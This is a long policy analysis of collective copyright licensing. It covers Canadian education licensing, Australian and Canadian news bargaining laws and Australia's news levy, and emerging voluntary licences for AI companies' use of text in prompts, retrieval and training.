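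Educational publishers were more exposed because schools are their main customers. Oxford University Press closed its Canadian schools division in 2014, and Access Copyright's supporters blame unpaid copying. But schools were also buying fewer printed textbooks and using more free online material, so the division might have closed anyway.

Universities reply that they still pay for what their students read. They spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on library materials, much of it on digital subscriptions that let students download articles and chapters. A licence at C$26 for each of about a million students would cost much less, about C$26 million, but many universities saw no reason to pay Access Copyright again for works they had already licensed directly.

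This is a good argument against double payment, but it doesn't show that the same people received the money. Journal subscriptions go largely to multinational academic publishers, whose authors usually receive no royalties from them. A Canadian poet whose work appears in a photocopied anthology gains nothing when a university buys more chemistry journals. The argument is also weaker for schools, which buy far fewer digital subscriptions.

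Researchers could compare how many new textbooks and other school titles publishers released in Quebec and in the rest of Canada before and after 2012. Quebec is an imperfect comparison group because its French-language market is different, and researchers would also need to account for differences in school budgets and the shift to digital material. No well-known study has done this, so although Canada provides strong evidence that a licence can collapse when the law lets users decline it, it provides only weak evidence about how much new writing disappears as a result.

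## News bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada both tried to make Google and Meta pay for news through a news bargaining code, a law that pushes large platforms to negotiate payments with news publishers under threat of arbitration or another penalty. The platforms could avoid paying by no longer carrying news, whereas Canadian schools stopped paying Access Copyright because they could go on copying without its licence. Australian publishers mostly made their own deals, so the Australian code isn't collective licensing in the strict sense. In Canada, a single body shares out Google's money, much as a collecting society would.

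### A threat that Australia never carried out

Under Australia's 2021 code, the Treasurer can designate a platform that has far more bargaining power than news publishers. A designated platform must negotiate with any registered news business that asks. To register, a business must have annual revenue of more than A$150,000 and produce news for Australians to professional standards. If they can't agree on a price within three months, the dispute can go to arbitration. In *Parliament passes News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, Fletcher (2021), the communications minister at the time, presented the law as a framework for good-faith negotiation backed by arbitration.

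Each side then submits one final offer, and the arbitrators normally have to choose one or the other. Suppose they think a publisher's news is worth A$30 million a year to the platform. If the platform offers A$20 million and the publisher asks for A$60 million, they will choose the platform's offer because it is closer. The publisher would have done better to ask for A$35 million. Both sides therefore have a reason to make a moderate offer, or to settle before the arbitrators choose. A platform that refuses to take part risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its Australian turnover.

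No Treasurer has designated a platform. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and in February Facebook, which Meta owns, blocked news there for about a week. The government then amended the bill so that the Treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. If Google and Meta voluntarily paid enough publishers, they could avoid arbitration with any publisher.

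The platforms signed more than 30 deals worth about A$250 million a year, according to a speech by an opposition senator, Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*. In The Guardian's *Labor's news levy for tech giants is much needed* (2026), Rod Sims, who ran the competition regulator when it designed the code, puts the total since the code began at about A$1 billion, or roughly A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential, so both figures are only informed estimates.

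Sims also writes that virtually all publishers, large and small, got deals. The big companies did, including News Corp, Nine and the public broadcaster ABC. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, negotiated as a group for its members. But Meta turned down SBS, another public broadcaster, and The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, although Google paid both. Meta had already signed the largest companies, so refusing two more did little to increase its risk of designation. Publishers too small to register could not have taken either platform to arbitration.

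### What happened to jobs

The code did not require publishers to spend the money on journalism or to report how they spent it. The clearest case of new hiring is the ABC, which said its deals paid for about 60 journalists in regional areas. If each journalist cost A$120,000 a year, that would come to A$7.2 million, about 3 percent of the estimated annual total. Other publishers hired too, but they might have hired reporters in 2021 even without the deals, since advertising was recovering from the pandemic.

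In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals, which press reports had valued at about A$70 million a year. Three months later Nine said it would cut about 200 jobs, up to 90 of them in publishing, and blamed the loss of Meta's money and weak advertising. This suggests that the payments had supported some jobs, but Nine didn't separate the two causes, and a company cutting jobs has a motive to blame Meta.

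Money that prevents a layoff sustains journalism as much as money that pays for a new hire, but its effect is harder to detect. Researchers could compare newsrooms that Meta paid with similar ones it refused, to see whether the paid newsrooms grew faster and then shrank faster after 2024. However, Meta refused few outlets, and the two best-known are unusual because one has public funding and the other relies on academics. No well-known study has used this comparison to measure how many jobs or stories the code produced.

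### Australia puts a price on leaving

Meta had no duty to renew its deals because it was not a designated platform, though Henderson told the Senate that it had broken the law by ending them. If the government had designated Meta, the company could have removed news again, since the code covers only platforms that carry news. According to Henderson, Sims favoured an amendment that would have treated a platform as carrying news whether or not it did. The government instead chose a tax, which it called the News Bargaining Incentive.

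The Australian government announced the plan in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. It applies to companies with a large search or social media service in Australia and more than A$250 million in Australian digital advertising revenue, currently Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn. Stan (2026) emphasises in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that these companies owe the charge even if they host no news. Fahey (2026) reports in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* that the rate rose from 2.25 percent in the April draft to 2.5 percent and finally 2.75 percent.

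Platforms can reduce the charge by paying publishers. A law firm's summary, JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), explains that each dollar paid to a small or medium news business takes two dollars off the charge, and each dollar paid to a larger one takes off A$1.50. A platform must make new payments to at least eight separate news companies to qualify. For an imaginary platform with A$4 billion in Australian advertising revenue, the charge is A$110 million, and its choices look like this:

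| What the platform does | Charge it still owes | Payments to publishers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | A$110 million | None | A$110 million |
| Signs deals with larger publishers only | None | A$73.3 million | A$73.3 million |
| Signs deals with small and medium publishers only | None | A$55 million | A$55 million |

Refusing to deal therefore costs 50 percent more than dealing with large publishers, as Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, described it in an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026). The tax rules probably widen the gap. Companies can't deduct the charge from their taxable income, according to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) notice *News bargaining incentive*. If a deal counts as an ordinary business expense, A$73.3 million in payments would cost about A$51 million after the deduction at Australia's 30 percent company tax rate, less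 than half the charge.

Deals with any one news company can offset no more than a quarter of the charge. In the example, that limits the credit from one company to A$27.5 million, which the platform would earn by paying a large publisher A$18.3 million. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that the government briefly lowered the limit to 17 percent but restored it after Nine and News Corp objected. The Local and Independent News Association, which represents smaller publishers, supported the overall plan but warned in *News Bargaining Incentive draft legislation* (2026) that the draft could entrench the largest media companies. The doubled credit for small publishers and the minimum of eight deals, up from four in the original plan, partly address that concern.

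If platforms pay the charge, the government passes the money on to publishers under a formula described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Australian Associated Press, the national news agency, gets 5 percent, and another 5 percent goes into grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. Registered publishers share the remaining 90 percent according to how many full-time editorial workers they employ. Reporters and editors count, as do some freelancers, but presenters and opinion writers don't. Each worker counts as 1.2 if their employer has less than A$50 million in revenue or serves a regional, remote or diverse community.

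In the example, A$99 million would remain for registered publishers. If they employed 5,000 workers at the standard weight and 2,500 at the higher one, they would receive A$12,375 for each worker in the first group and A$14,850 for each in the second. Nearly all of this would pay for people who already had jobs. If the subsidy led publishers to hire 5 percent more people, or 375, the scheme would have spent A$264,000 for each additional job. Recipients must maintain their staff numbers for the following year, so some of the money might prevent job cuts. A formula like this one still pays for new work more directly than a royalty on old articles does.

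Publishers as a group would receive A$110 million if the platforms signed no deals, instead of A$73.3 million or less. But each publisher has a reason to sign anyway, because the law doesn't stop a publisher with a deal from also claiming its share of the fund. Once a platform has enough deals to cancel its charge, it has little reason to pay anyone else. Publishers will therefore compete over who gets the money more than they bargain over the total. UTS concludes that power "hasn't really shifted", because platforms still choose which publishers to pay.

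Henderson said Treasury expected the scheme to yield A$200 million to A$250 million a year at the 2.5 percent rate. At the final rate, that estimate would be A$220 million to A$275 million, close to the value of the 2021 deals before adjusting for inflation. The law took effect on 27 August 2026 and covers the 2025–26 financial year. For companies that report by calendar year, that period starts in January 2025. UTS thinks the fund could have a lot to distribute in its first year because some platforms had few qualifying deals in that period. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* warns that, after that, a platform must sign deals before the end of its own reporting year to count them against that year's charge.

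The other threat to the law comes from Washington. CCIA, an American trade group that represents companies such as Google and Meta, argues in *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the charge discriminates against American companies and breaches Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. It wants the US government to prepare a response. CCIA also objects that a platform owes the charge even if it gains nothing from news. That criticism is fair if the charge is meant as a price for news, but it has less force if the charge is a tax on advertising that happens to fund journalism. In that case, the Australian government has to defend it as a tax.

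### Canada's law and Meta's block

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023. The Act requires large platforms that make news available, including by linking to it, to bargain with publishers, with final-offer arbitration if talks fail. A platform can get an exemption by reaching enough voluntary agreements. Unlike the Australian code, the Act applies without a minister having to designate a platform. Meta could avoid the Act only by dropping news, and it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. The block was still in place in early December 2026.

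Google also threatened to remove news, but it reached an agreement with the government in November 2023 and now pays C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to one organisation. Earlier draft rules would have required about C$172 million from Google and C$62 million from Meta, so publishers get less than half of the C$234 million the government had planned.

The Canadian Journalism Collective, an independent non-profit, distributes the money and made its first payments in 2025. The rules reserve 7 percent for CBC/Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, and up to 30 percent for private broadcasters. Newspapers and online publishers share the rest. Within each group, each company receives money in proportion to the hours its journalists work. In the first round, publishers of written news received roughly C$14,000 per full-time journalist. Broadcasters received less per journalist because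 their combined share is capped.

A payment of C$14,000 covers a fifth of the cost of employing a reporter at C$70,000 a year. Canada's tax credit for newsroom salaries has been worth more, up to C$29,750 per employee since 2023. Neither payment depends on adding staff, so most of the money supports existing jobs. Some of Google's C$100 million also replaced what it had been paying Canadian publishers under earlier deals. The publishers never disclosed how much those deals were worth, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the money is new.

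Publishers also lost visitors from Facebook and Instagram. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, tracked Canadian outlets' social media accounts for a year after the block began. Likes, comments and shares on the outlets' Facebook and Instagram posts fell by about 85 percent. Across all social media, engagement fell by 43 percent because the outlets didn't make up the loss on other services. About 30 percent of local outlets stopped posting on social media altogether. Local outlets were probably hit hardest because many had relied on Facebook to find readers, and a small newsroom can't easily build a new audience on YouTube or TikTok.

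The researchers also found in a public survey that only about a fifth of Canadians knew about the block. Many still thought they were getting news on Facebook, some of it from screenshots that other users had posted. The engagement figures don't measure reading, and someone who can't find a story on Facebook may go to the newspaper's website. The figures are therefore better evidence of what happened to outlets' presence on social media than of how much less news Canadians read.

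Before the block, Meta had estimated that it sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks a year, worth more than C$230 million, or about 12 cents a click. Meta had an obvious interest in a high figure. Google's C$100 million would make up for losing all those clicks only if publishers had earned an average of about 5 cents or less from each. If they had earned 2 cents a click in advertising and new subscriptions, the loss would be C$38 million. At 10 cents, it would be C$190 million, almost twice what Google pays. Publishers also didn't share the gains and losses equally. A large newspaper whose readers come straight to its website kept most of its audience and received money for every reporter, while a small outlet that depended on Facebook and had too few journalists to qualify lost traffic and received nothing.

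Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, which represents many journalists, counts 142 local outlets that closed in the past five years (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). That period began before Meta blocked news in Canada, and local papers were already closing as advertising moved online, so the count is weak evidence of the block's effect. The closures do show that Google's money hasn't been enough to stop the decline.

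### Canada reconsiders

Meta is now trying to have the law changed. Its Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told *Politico* that the company hoped to restore news by the end of 2026, probably as part of a Canada-US trade agreement (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Heer sees the interview as a pressure tactic and notes that Canada dropped its digital services tax the year before.

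*Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on the opinionated media-policy blog MediaPolicy.ca, gives the rumoured terms. Meta would bring news back and receive an exemption from the Act without paying for links. It would also resume talks with its preferred Canadian publishers about licensing their articles for its AI products. The only sources for these terms are one anonymous official and Meta itself, and the head of the newspaper industry's association doubts that a deal exists. Unifor has asked the government to reject any deal that brings in less than Google's C$100 million a year.

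Meanwhile, Canada has been moving the cost to taxpayers. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor and long-standing critic of the Act, puts the latest federal budget's new and renewed support for culture and news at about C$1.5 billion. He says this includes half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalists' salaries, which broadcasters can now claim too, and a permanent doubling of a programme that funds local reporting. Geist takes this as proof that the government has largely abandoned its attempt to make platforms pay. That is a slight overstatement, since Google is still paying, though its agreement ends in 2029.

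### Who loses more when the links disappear

Publishers in Spain and Germany had already sought payment for links. A Spanish law that took effect in January 2015 gave publishers a right to compensation from news aggregators, websites that list headlines from many outlets. Publishers couldn't waive the right, and a collecting society was supposed to collect the money. Google News, which carried no advertising in Spain, closed its Spanish edition in December 2014, so the society had no claim against it.

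The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil estimated the 8 to 14 percent fall in visits mentioned earlier by comparing Spanish news sites with similar sites elsewhere before and after the shutdown. Smaller outlets lost proportionally more, and advertising revenue fell too. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal used individual browsing records to compare people who had used Google News with similar people who hadn't. After the shutdown, the former users read about 20 percent less news overall and visited publishers' own pages about 10 percent less. Small publishers suffered almost all of the loss, because readers without Google News went straight to newspapers they already knew.

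Germany gave publishers a similar right in 2013 but let them waive it. VG Media, a collecting society that represented about 200 publishers' websites, demanded payment from Google. In October 2014 Google said it would show only headlines for those sites, without extracts or pictures. Within weeks, most of the publishers gave Google permission to show extracts and pictures for free. Axel Springer, one of the country's largest publishers, held out for four of its sites. It reported that visits from Google's search results fell by nearly 40 percent and visits from Google News by nearly 80 percent, and the company gave in that November. Calzada and Gil found that total visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by about 8 percent, while other sites that had withheld permission saw no clear change.

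These studies show that publishers lose readers when links disappear, but not how much the platform loses. Google tested this in late 2024 by removing European news publishers from search results for 1 percent of its users in eight countries for about ten weeks. It reported that advertising revenue didn't change measurably and that search use fell by less than 1 percent. Google had a clear interest in publishing this result, but it is plausible because few advertisers want to appear beside a search for election results. A test on 1 percent of users can't show what would happen if Google removed news permanently and everyone knew about it.

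Facebook seems to have lost even less in Canada. Data from two analytics companies showed little change in how many Canadians used it, or for how long, in the first weeks after the block. Meta had long said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) reports that the company made a similar argument against the Australian charge, saying that news organisations post their stories voluntarily because they gain readers and advertising revenue.

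Patrick Holder, Haaris Mateen, Anya Schiffrin and Haris Tabakovic reached a very different conclusion in 2023. They estimated that Google owed American publishers US$10 billion to US$12 billion a year and that Meta owed US$1.9 billion. They attributed a share of the platforms' advertising revenue to news and split that share equally between platforms and publishers. This may be a reasonable view of what publishers deserve, but a platform that keeps nearly all of its revenue after removing news won't agree to pay that much unless a law makes removing news expensive.

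### The ceiling on what a platform will pay

The most a platform will pay for news is V + L, where V is the profit it would lose by dropping news and L is what it would still owe by law afterward. Under the Canadian Act, L is zero for a platform that removes all news. Meta evidently thought V was small, so it removed news. V was larger for Google, because a search engine that can't find newspaper articles looks broken, and Google agreed to pay after the government lowered the price.

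The corresponding figure for publishers, T, is their profit from visitors the platform sends. If no law applies and the two sides share the total gain equally, the platform pays publishers (V − T) / 2. Suppose news brings a platform C$10 million a year in profit and the platform's links bring publishers C$30 million. The payment is then minus C$10 million, meaning publishers should pay the platform. Meta believes roughly this about Facebook. The profit from these visitors also explains why newspapers that wanted money for links spent years making those links as attractive as possible.

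Australia's new law works by raising L. In the earlier example, a platform that drops news still owes A$110 million, so it gains nothing by leaving. This makes the law a much stronger threat than the 2021 code. However, the law does little to establish a price for news, because payments now depend on the tax rate and advertising revenue. A legislature that did the same to AI companies would rely on its power to tax them, which a trade dispute or a change of government could weaken.

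### Whether AI companies can do without news

V is probably larger for an AI assistant than for Facebook. People can enjoy Facebook without news, but they expect an assistant to answer a question about yesterday's election, and a competitor will answer it if theirs doesn't. Meta seems to recognize this difference. It refuses to pay for links in Canada, but MediaPolicy.ca lists AI licensing deals between Meta and Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and *Le Monde*. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta added a deal with the magazine publisher in November 2026.

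Other companies are paying too. Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organisations whose journalism will appear in its assistant, Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026). In October 2026 Google had 400 publications in a pilot programme for AI features in its news products, according to its announcement, *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reports that Google acknowledged paying them. Few of these companies disclose prices, so the deals show that news has some value to AI companies but not how much.

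T is also likely to be smaller, because readers who are satisfied with an AI answer are less likely to visit the publisher, as the AI Overviews experiment found. Publishers therefore lose less by blocking AI companies. A higher V and a lower T should both raise the payment under the formula above.

But an AI company that needs news doesn't need every publisher. Dozens of outlets cover a national election, and a company with licences from Reuters and two or three large newspapers can report the result without paying anyone else. V may be close to zero for any one publisher even if it is high for news as a whole. Exclusive investigations are harder to replace, as is coverage of a town council meeting that only one reporter attended, but few people in any given month will ask an assistant about that council. Voluntary deals will therefore tend to go to large publishers, as Meta's did in Australia.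 According to MediaPolicy.ca, Meta has no AI deals with Canadian publishers.

Publishers would have a stronger threat if they refused together, but a joint refusal can fail, as it did in Germany. VG Media represented many publishers there, but readers could still find news from others, and its members lost visitors every day they refused. A group that refused AI companies would probably last longer if AI answers already sent its members few visitors. It would also need permission under competition law. The Australian and Canadian laws both give that permission for bargaining with the platforms they cover.

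### Whether either law reaches AI answers

Australia's charge excludes search services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to JWS. It still covers conventional search engines that use these models to summarise results. Google therefore owes the charge on advertising in its ordinary search results even when an AI Overview appears above them. OpenAI owes nothing for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews can answer the same question from the same newspaper article.

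An AI licence might still reduce the charge a platform owes. The law gives credit for payments that support news production, and for payments connected with a platform making a publisher's news available online. If Google paid a newspaper to show its reporting in AI answers, the payment would probably qualify. A payment for training alone seems less certain to qualify, because training doesn't make any article available to the public.

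Under Canada's Online News Act, a platform makes news available if it reproduces any part of a story or helps people reach it. A chatbot that quotes or links to an article arguably does so, but one that only restates the facts may not. Nobody has tested this, and regulators have applied the Act only to Google and Meta. Several of the country's largest publishers instead sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2024. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that the government consider updating the Act to deal with AI, according to MediaPolicy.ca, but no minister has committed to doing so.

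Both laws target products that AI is changing. Google has been rebuilding its search page around AI answers, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the company to raise this change when its Canadian agreement ends in 2029, since paying for links is hard to justify if people have stopped clicking on them. In Australia, Google could eventually argue that the charge no longer applies to its search page because a page made up mostly of AI answers relies primarily on a language model.

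## Voluntary collective licences for AI use of text

Since 2024, collecting societies have added AI use to the licences they already sell to businesses and designed new licences for companies that build AI, without waiting for lawmakers to make AI companies pay. All of these licences are voluntary, so a writer or publisher can stay out and an AI company can decline to buy. So far, most buyers have been companies that use AI, and very few have been companies that build it.

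### What the licences permit

A prompt is the text a person gives an AI tool, such as a journal article that an employee pastes into a chatbot with a request for a summary. Societies usually license the use of works in prompts separately from retrieval and training. Some training licences also cover fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, such as reading medical notes.

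The main licences come from the CLA in Britain, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States, Australia's Copyright Agency, and a new American body for web publishers, the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). ILC grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets website owners state their terms to AI companies.

| Licence | Uses covered | Price basis | Distribution rule | AI developers that have signed |
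|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA business licence | Prompts, since May 2025 | Part of an employer's licence fee | The CLA pays societies for writers, publishers and artists | None, because employers buy it |
| CLA Generative AI Solution | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval | A licence fee, with no public price | No public split between writers and publishers | None named |
| CCC annual licence | AI use inside a company, since July 2024 | Part of an employer's annual fee | Surveys of what staff use | None, because employers buy it |
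| CCC AI Systems Training License | Training, including for products sold to others | No public price | No public rule | None known |
| Copyright Agency business licence | Prompts: news since May 2025, other texts planned for mid-2026 | Part of an employer's annual fee | Fixed shares for each type of publication | None, because employers buy it |
| RSL standard | Whatever the publisher allows | The publisher's own terms | Set by each deal | None had complied by November 2025 |
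| ILC blanket licence | Retrieval and AI answers | A fee that depends on revenue | How much text an answer uses, and whether it credits the source | Yahoo |

### Employers pay for prompts

Prompt licences, which cover the use of copyrighted text in AI prompts, already bring in money. Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI* reported that CCC began selling AI rights for internal company use in July 2024. The British licence covers only tools that do not learn from what users type into them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. Australia's licence also excludes training, as Copyright Agency's *Extension to Annual Business Licence for news media content in prompts* (2025) explains.

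These licences are easy to sell because the buyers are law firms, banks and health companies that already pay a collecting society for copying articles. Chatbot developers are not party to the licences and pay nothing under them.

Copyright Agency doesn't report its prompt income separately, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The business licence brought in A$8.9 million in the period to March 2026, including prompt fees, according to Copyright Agency's *Annual Business License May 2026* (2026). Administration took 14.9 percent and a cultural fund 1.5 percent, which left A$7.44 million. Because the prompt licence covered only news media, the society raised the share for newspapers and magazines from 49 to 52 percent. Suppose it chose the new share so that newspapers and magazines would receive all the prompt fees. If x is those fees in millions of dollars, then

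0.49 × (8.9 − x) + x = 0.52 × 8.9

and x is about 0.52. Prompts would have earned about A$520,000, or A$440,000 after deductions. That would pay for between three and four journalists at the A$120,000 each assumed earlier for the ABC.

The income could grow, since the extension was less than a year old. In June 2026 Copyright Agency and the CLA agreed to let each other's business customers use their members' works in prompts (Copyright Agency, 2026). British publishers are also considering whether to allow schools and universities to use their works in prompts (ALPSP, *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions*, 2026).

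Dividing the money fairly is harder. CCC surveys a sample of companies about what their staff use and pays publishers every six months, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. Employees may remember which journals they read but not which articles they pasted into a chatbot months earlier. CCC's research found that only 62 percent of employees knew that their company's copyright policy covered using other people's work with AI.

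### Retrieval inside companies and on the web

Publishers also earn royalties when AI systems retrieve their articles, mostly for use inside companies. Factiva, Dow Jones's news database, lets corporate clients connect their private AI systems to its articles. Its software records each use, so it can pay publishers per query. Digiday reports that about 5,000 of the 30,000 publishers in Factiva's network have opted in. Factiva is a commercial business whose owner also publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, but it shows that a shared intermediary can count retrievals and pay publishers for them.

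Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), told Digiday that it was too early to calculate how much publishers earn this way. PLS, the British society that passes CLA money to publishers, pays out more than £50 million a year in total. Half of that comes from corporate licensing, so societies at least have a long-standing relationship with the likely customers.

RSL gives publishers on the open web a standard way to set terms for AI use of their text, which they add to robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Publishers can offer text for free, ask for attribution, or charge by subscription, per crawler visit or per answer that uses the text, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. The file cannot itself stop a crawler that ignores it, and in November 2025 Digiday reported that AI companies had yet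 to comply. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, have signed up to check crawlers against the standard. Their help matters more than the file because they can block a crawler before it reaches the page.

ILC sells a blanket licence on behalf of these publishers. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that it launched on 12 November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. Its first customer is Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) explains that Yahoo's fee depends on revenue, but ILC won't disclose the amount. ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione that the percentage rises as revenue grows,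 so that new companies can afford to enter. PRS's bands for British radio stations work the same way.

Payment depends on how much of a publisher's text the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to Deck (2026), who excerpts that article for Nieman Lab. Checking a fact against an article might earn the publisher less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press. This rule seems sensible because an answer that shows more of an article is more likely to replace a visit. The rule also favours new reporting whenever people ask about current events. ILC intends to keep its running costs to 10 percent or less, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026).

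ILC pays the owner of the content, so a blogger who joins can keep the money, but a freelancer's share depends on her contract with the publisher.

Yahoo's deal is limited evidence of demand, because Yahoo is a large publisher as well as an AI company and backed RSL from the start. It may therefore receive money from the scheme as well as pay into it. ILC announced no deal with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic at its launch.

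Mather Economics, a firm that analyses data for publishers, estimated on the same day that collective licensing could pay publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and a model of how training data improves AI. British commercial stations pay PRS at most 5.25 percent, even though the law clearly requires them to have permission for its songs. AI companies have little obvious reason to volunteer three times that rate while courts are still deciding whether they owe anything. At a webinar for news publishers that Veseling covered, RSL's head of partnerships, John Boyden, also spoke of a $100 billion opportunity but acknowledged that most publishers currently receive "effectively zero".

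### Training licences still lack a known buyer

The CLA planned to launch its training licence in the third quarter of 2025. The first stage opened in March 2026, when PLS began asking publishers to opt in. Publishers choose whether to allow training, fine-tuning, retrieval or a combination, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. AI companies can then pay to access the works through an online store. The CLA also offers buyers an indemnity, a promise to protect them against certain losses. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the CLA had begun early talks with AI companies by March. The CLA has not publicly named a buyer.

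West gave Tobitt three reasons to expect one. Websites are blocking crawlers, so good text is getting harder to find. Lawsuits are multiplying, and a licence offers legal certainty. He also thinks AI companies realise they can't keep withholding income from the people who produce what they need.

The argument about access seems the most persuasive, especially for specialist publications that a developer would struggle to assemble one by one. Legal certainty depends on the courts, and a British licence offers less of it to a company that trains its models in America. The appeal to AI companies' long-term interest is weak even if they agree with it, because every developer benefits when people keep writing, whether or not it helped to pay them, and so each would rather have its competitors pay.

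In the United States, CCC offers its training licence to developers and to companies that build AI products for outside customers, according to News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025). No large developer appears to have announced buying one. Copyright Agency is still consulting its members about training and retrieval, according to its *Collective licensing for AI* (2026). APRA AMCOS, Australia's music society, complains that no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This claim must exclude direct deals, since News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI covers its Australian newspapers, but it is consistent with the experience of collecting societies elsewhere.

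### Whose permission a society holds

A collecting society can license only the uses its members have authorised. A writer who joined one in 1995 to collect photocopying money may not have authorised it to license AI training.

Collecting societies have been more willing to presume consent for the use of works in prompts than for training. Copyright Agency decided that most members' existing arrangements covered prompts, and it lets members who object untick a box (Copyright Agency's *Managing participation in Annual Business Licence extension to staff use* (2024)). PLS has asked British publishers whether it should include them by default in the planned education licence. For training, PLS includes only publishers that opt in.

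Asking members before licensing their work respects their wishes but leaves the society with fewer works to license. Only about one in six publishers in Factiva's network has opted in to AI use, though these may be the larger ones.

A publisher's consent may also not be enough. A publisher can license a book for training only if its contract with the author gives it that right, and contracts from before the AI boom seldom mention training. Wiggin's *AI Licences* describes an ALCS survey of its members about prompt and training licences. It also mentions a poll in which 97 percent of responding Society of Authors members refused consent to AI developers using their work without permission, credit or payment. That refusal did not extend to paid licences, and Wiggin reports that ALCS has continued to develop one with the support of many of its members.

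The Nordic extended collective licence could fill some of the gaps. In a hypothetical example, a Danish society represents 7,000 of the country's 10,000 professional authors and sells an AI company a training licence. The law extends the licence to the other 3,000 on the same terms, and 200 of them opt out. The company can use the work of 9,800 authors instead of 7,000, and the society has to find and pay 2,800 people who never joined.

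Extended licensing might not work for AI. The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires the society to represent enough rightsholders for both the type of work and the particular rights it licenses. If only 1,000 of the 7,000 members have authorised AI training, the society probably can't rely on its members' photocopying mandates to license everybody else's work for training. The directive also limits an extended licence to uses within the country that adopts it, so a Danish licence would not cover copying in an American data centre.

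If the European text and data mining exception covers training, developers need a licence only for works whose owners have opted out. Some of those owners may want payment, but others may not want developers to use their work at all, and a society that issued an extended licence could override their refusal. Such a licence would help most with authors who opted out to get paid but never joined a society.

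Publishers can also object on principle. In October 2026 a group of rightsholder organisations wrote to Australia's prime minister to oppose a form of extended licensing that his government was reportedly considering. They also opposed legal protection for AI developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. In the letter, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), they argue that both ideas would let companies take work without asking and would destroy the developing voluntary market.

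The complaint about consent is fair, but large publishers also have a commercial reason to oppose a collective price, because it could undercut their own prices. A freelancer whom no AI company will ever approach for a licence has less to lose from a collective price. In November APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomed an Australian parliamentary committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work, which makes extended licensing there look less likely.

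### Whether licensing at this scale is feasible

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, argued in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 that collective licensing for AI training is difficult because there are so many works, their ownership is hard to establish and the payments are small. Matthew Stratton replied that professional text has a manageable number of licensors.

How much a licence would pay for each book depends on what other text it covers. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 130,000 tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If Meta had paid $1 billion for all of that text and divided it by length, the novel would have earned about $9. If it had paid the same sum for five million books and nothing else, each would have earned $200. Samuelson's worry about tiny payments is therefore much stronger for a licence covering the whole web than for one covering only books.

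Stratton seems right that a society could deal with the publishers of professional text. PLS represents more than 4,500 publishers, and music societies have far more members. In *Copyright + Technology Conference 2025 Keynote Address*, CCC's chief executive, Armstrong (2025), similarly offers CCC's experience of photocopying licences since 1978 as a guide for AI. But a manageable number of publishers doesn't solve the ownership problem. When HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to license some of its older nonfiction for AI training, it asked each book's authors for permission. A society would have to do the same for thousands of publishers at once, wherever contracts were unclear.

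In its May 2025 draft report on AI training, the US Copyright Office found that voluntary licensing was practical for some kinds of work but might not be for others. It recommended that the government let the market develop before stepping in. For any kind of work where the market failed, it suggested that Congress consider extended collective licensing, which it preferred to compulsory licences.

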